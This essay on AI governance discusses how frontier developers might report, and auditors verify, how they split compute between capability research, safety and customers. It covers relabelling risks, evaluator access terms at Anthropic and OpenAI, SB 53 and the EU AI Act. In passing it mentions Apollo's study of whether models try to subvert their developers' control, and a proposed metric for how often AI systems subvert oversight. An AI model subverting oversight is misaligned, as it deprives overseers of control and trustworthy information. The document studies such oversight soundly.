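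Notices also give overseers less information than a regular series. The agents' share of the example developer's compute rose by only two percentage points in a quarter, and an overseer who wants to follow automation needs that figure even when no threshold is near. A year without notices could mean that nothing happened or that the developer failed to report an event, unless executives have to certify each quarter that no event occurred and somebody can check.

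A notice would also contain the most recent information a developer ever discloses. If a rival obtained the notice about the example run in April, it would learn about the run nearly six months before the public did, which the reporting delay was meant to prevent.

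## Giving detail to auditors and governments instead of the public

A confidential notice gives a regulator information that the public doesn't get, and a whole compute report can work the same way. The developer keeps a record of every job, an auditor or government agency inspects it, and the public gets a few coarse figures with the auditor's signed attestation that they match the record. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a general case for this kind of third-party assessment at the leading AI companies.

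At the example developer, the public would learn that capability R&D took 62% of compute in the second quarter and that agents used 0.43 chip-hours for every chip-hour that went to customers. A regulator would also see final training's share jump to 25%, and the auditor would see the jobs behind each figure. A rival would know only what the public knows, unless someone with access leaked the details or was hacked. The arrangement fails if the auditor can't catch a false figure.

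### From the job log to the published figure

Dean and Larsen propose a four-step procedure that begins with the log. The log records each job's chip-hours and owner, along with links between jobs. The entry for an experiment includes its code and datasets, the agent that started it, and any jobs or agents the experiment started. The entry for an internal agent links to the research jobs it launched. An auditor who doubts a project's label can follow these links to see who began the project and what it led to.

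Next, the company sorts the jobs into categories and publishes each category's share. Dean and Larsen also want the company to state that it isn't doing capability work on outside compute or filing it under another label. Without that statement, a company could do either without saying anything false. They think three dangers would remain: executives who lie, gaming that involves no explicit lie, and conspiracies that the company's leaders don't know about.

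The last step is the audit, in which Lifland says the auditor must confirm that the compute they can see follows the claimed allocation and that the company has no other compute. Lifland considers verification essential to nearly every proposal for pacing, and publication desirable but less necessary.

The published report's descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen non-capability projects reveal more than they need to. A report every two weeks would produce about 780 descriptions a year. The number of times a project appears also shows its size, because the draws are weighted by compute. If the draws allow repeats, a project that uses a fifth of the non-capability compute will appear about six times in each report. After three months, a rival could estimate its share to within about three percentage points.

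The descriptions never cover projects the company classes as capability work, but safety projects can also reveal its plans. A project that tests the hacking abilities of an unreleased model suggests a launch is near. A project on supervising models that reason without readable text suggests a change in model design. And if the company misclassified a capability project as safety work, an honest description would give the method to its rivals.

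The company could instead give the descriptions to the auditor and publish only how many projects failed the check. The auditor could then draw a larger sample and read the code. If 300 random draws included no misfiled projects, the auditor could be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the non-capability compute was misfiled. The public would lose the chance to judge borderline cases, though publishing the descriptions a year late would partly restore it.

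### Capability work under another label

Coarse public categories hide relabelling as well as strategy. Suppose the example developer takes experiments that use 5% of its compute and calls them safety research. A full split would show experiments falling from 40% to 35% and safety doubling from 5% to 10%, so readers would want to know what the new safety work was. A report with only two categories would show capability R&D falling from 60% to 55% and everything else rising from 40% to 45%. Outsiders would see a modest slowdown in capability R&D and have no reason to ask questions.

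*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* makes the related argument that aggregates such as the ratio of training to inference compute provide little information about whether a developer is following the rules, so a verifier needs evidence about individual workloads. The paper considers two hostile states with the best hackers in the world, which is a much harder case than a company and its auditor, but in both cases the detail about workloads has to exist somewhere.

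A developer could hide the most research in the customer category. In Dean and Larsen's paced sample report, customers take 51% of compute, capability R&D 20% and non-capability R&D 11%. If a tenth of the non-capability R&D were really capability work, the true capability share would be 21%. If a tenth of the customer compute were really capability work, the true share would be 25%, a quarter more than reported. The sample of 30 projects wouldn't reveal this if it covers only research projects.

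Lifland points out that a company might also use another company's publicly available models for its own research. If two developers did this with each other's models, each could report the other's research as customer traffic. An auditor at only one of them would see a large customer but might not know what it was doing.

An auditor can check that no compute is missing from the log by comparing it with chip purchases, leases, cloud bills and electricity use. The example developer's fleet should produce about 2.2 billion H100-hours a quarter, including idle time. If the log adds up to only 2.1 billion, the gap is equivalent to about 45,000 chips running for the whole quarter. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) lists both the amount and the allocation of compute among the things that outsiders can verify now or will be able to soon. The amount is easier to verify.

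To check the allocation, the auditor can look for jobs whose chip use or traffic doesn't match their labels. Customer traffic usually comes from many accounts and rises and falls with the working day, while a training run keeps a large block of chips busy day and night. Customer compute that doubles without a rise in revenue or tokens needs an explanation. The auditor can also read a sample of the code, check whether later training runs used a project's results, and interview the staff who worked on the project. Two auditors could classify the same sample separately, and how often they disagreed would show how much of the error comes from unclear definitions.

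Some customers' contracts forbid the developer from keeping their conversations. Dean and Larsen's log would hold no transcripts for this traffic, so an auditor couldn't check directly what it was for. *Auditor in a box* suggests that a language model trusted by both the developer and the auditor could read the conversations in a secure environment, looking only for what the two had agreed on beforehand. Someone would still have to decide what happens when the model is wrong.

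The definition of capability work also affects how easy it is to cheat. Westover and Sheffield want a definition on which reasonable experts would largely agree, even if they disagree about how useful a given project is. They suggest counting narrow safety work, narrow product development or both as capability work if their proposed exemptions cause too many disputes. That would simplify the audit but hurt safety research. They also treat jobs that use little compute as negligible, though Anthropic's $18,000 project shows that small jobs can matter.

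Even the 6% error that Dean and Larsen expect from heavier auditing leaves some room for cheating. If it means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported using 20% for capability R&D might be using 26%, which is 30% more. By Greenblatt's formula, its software progress would be about 13% faster than the public thought if research labour stayed the same, and 30% faster if labour also grew by 30%. An error that size is tolerable for checking a cut from 66% to 20%, but useless for checking a 5% safety share or the 5% ceiling on capability R&D that AI Futures Project's proposal implies.

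The 6% figure is also a forecast about audits that nobody has carried out. In the version on the AI Futures Project's blog, Dean and Larsen write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" and that they published quickly because the matter was urgent.

### What evaluators can see and publish now

The closest existing arrangement is at Anthropic, which announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to that of its own employees (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has six people, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). According to Сизов (*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026), they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams.

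Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what the redaction covers. Anthropic had a broader right over METR's November assessment, when it could require redaction of anything not already public.

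Those examples don't include compute, but Anthropic names "compute or training information" among the commercially sensitive details that it can't share with the public and will show to evaluators. Together with the evaluator monitoring Anthropic planned in September, this would give evaluators more detail about compute than the public gets, though the company hasn't committed to a regular audited figure.

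In 2025, METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. Anthropic told METR how much effective compute had grown between models, which helped METR judge a claim that the public couldn't check. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the November 2026 assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, and that METR accepted no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. Checking the labels on every fortnightly report would take a permanent team.

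OpenAI's arrangements are newer and narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements on alignment and safeguards work with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that test or study AI models. OpenAI's list of what assessors may see, depending on the assessment, includes model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, but not records of how the company divides its compute. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication.

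Apollo Research describes its work in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce describes its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes more of Apollo's terms.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators study | What the company can keep out of print | What the evaluators can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
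| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model architectures | Say whether they think a redaction is justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable; staff conversations that OpenAI won't confirm, unless Apollo can establish the finding independently | Explain how the limits affected their conclusions |
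| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Report which requests for access OpenAI refused; give the full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

Of these terms, Transluce's ability to report to the board committee is the most useful for a compute audit. If OpenAI cut a figure from the public version, a body with authority over the company would still see it. But OpenAI also approves Transluce's staff and decides on each request for further access, so a compute auditor under those terms could see only the jobs that the company chose to show. That might be enough for Lifland's first check, but not for the second, which is whether anything is missing.

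OpenAI and its evaluators already disagree about the scope of outside assessments. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees, but credits OpenAI with choosing credible partners when nobody had forced it to. In early December, Apollo's head of research said that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that other researchers warned the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

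Evaluators that hold a developer's secrets also become targets for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. If evaluators work on the developer's premises and use its laptops, fewer copies of the compute log are kept elsewhere.

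Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* raises the concern that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Methods for counting chip-hours should go out of date more slowly than methods for testing a model's behaviour, but methods for judging what a computing job was for may not, especially when agents start most of the jobs.

### What the law protects

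Dean and Larsen propose first publishing compute reports under California's SB 53, which passed in 2025. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. The state's public records law doesn't apply to these summaries.

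The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it doesn't require a company to report how it divides its compute. A developer that added the full split to its published framework could redact the figure for final training as a trade secret, though readers would at least know that something was missing. The confidential summary would be a better place for the detail.

SB 53 also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's compute bill for July to September 2026 averages about $4.5 million an hour, so the maximum fine would cover about 13 minutes of its compute. This supports Dean and Larsen's preference for moving the reports into financial filings or under stricter regulation.

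The EU's AI Act requires more compute data, but only about individual models. Article 78 obliges officials to protect trade secrets and to request only data they strictly need. The second duty might make it hard for the Commission to demand a company-wide split under the present Act. The code of practice also lets developers remove sensitive commercial information from the published summaries of their safety reports.

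Legally, figures on research agents fit most naturally in reports on internal use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) proposes a single format that would satisfy SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code, with some indicators, such as those on insider threats, going mainly to regulators. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* sorts the information to be disclosed into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and weighs the benefits and risks of disclosing each. Research agents' share of compute would fit under usage. Federal disclosure is still at the proposal stage. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would give the federal government a closer look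 at AI's role in building new models.

### Who should hold the detail

Chan and colleagues recommend that companies confidentially report four of the paper's metrics to governments: how they distribute compute, what share of R&D spending goes on capital, how they use AI in high-stakes decisions, and how often AI systems subvert oversight. They argue that the metrics are most useful together, because each makes up for weaknesses in the others. For example, a regulator that saw AI agents' share of compute rise would want to know whether the agents were also causing more incidents, and companies are unlikely to publish all of that information.

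The strongest argument against this approach, made by AI Futures Project, is that if only a few officials see the information, most of the experts they can consult on the latest research will work for the companies they are regulating. Independent evaluators with access like METR's partly address this problem, because they can advise officials without depending on a developer for their income. Checking a total is also closer to accounting than to AI research, so officials would need expert help mainly with the labels, where the objection still applies.

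The project would prefer near-total openness, as part of an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. Nearly all code, experiments and AI reasoning from research data centres would be public, as would the compute split. Model weights, some training data and a few other details would stay secret. The plan would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second to make the weights harder to steal. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter could still be copied out in about 12 days, so the weights would need other protection too.

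The argument for openness covers much more than compute. Thousands of outsiders could look for violations that a small team of auditors would miss, and more researchers could work on safety with the latest models. Companies would also have less reason to race for better algorithms if their competitors could see the results immediately.

One risk of openness is that secret projects could use the algorithms too. AI Futures Project makes a very rough estimate that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full openness, 47% if auditors released filtered reports, and 14% if researchers and auditors had to stay inside the secure site. It replies that the agreement would slow the discovery of new algorithms, and that it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. That reply depends on the agreement, since a developer that opened its research alone today would give its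 rivals far more than any compute report would and get nothing back. An overseer who only wants to check a compute cap also needs much less openness.

Companies can publish selected figures voluntarily, as Anthropic did in September, without waiting for a new law, and their methods can become a standard for others. Dean and Larsen think that once companies have built and tested a verified reporting process, regulators could write rules faster, and companies that slow down could prove it to their competitors.

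A company that chooses what to publish can stop when the figures become embarrassing. It could limit that freedom by agreeing in advance to a reporting schedule and letting its auditor announce any late or missing report. Apollo already has a limited version of this, the right to explain publicly what OpenAI withheld from it.
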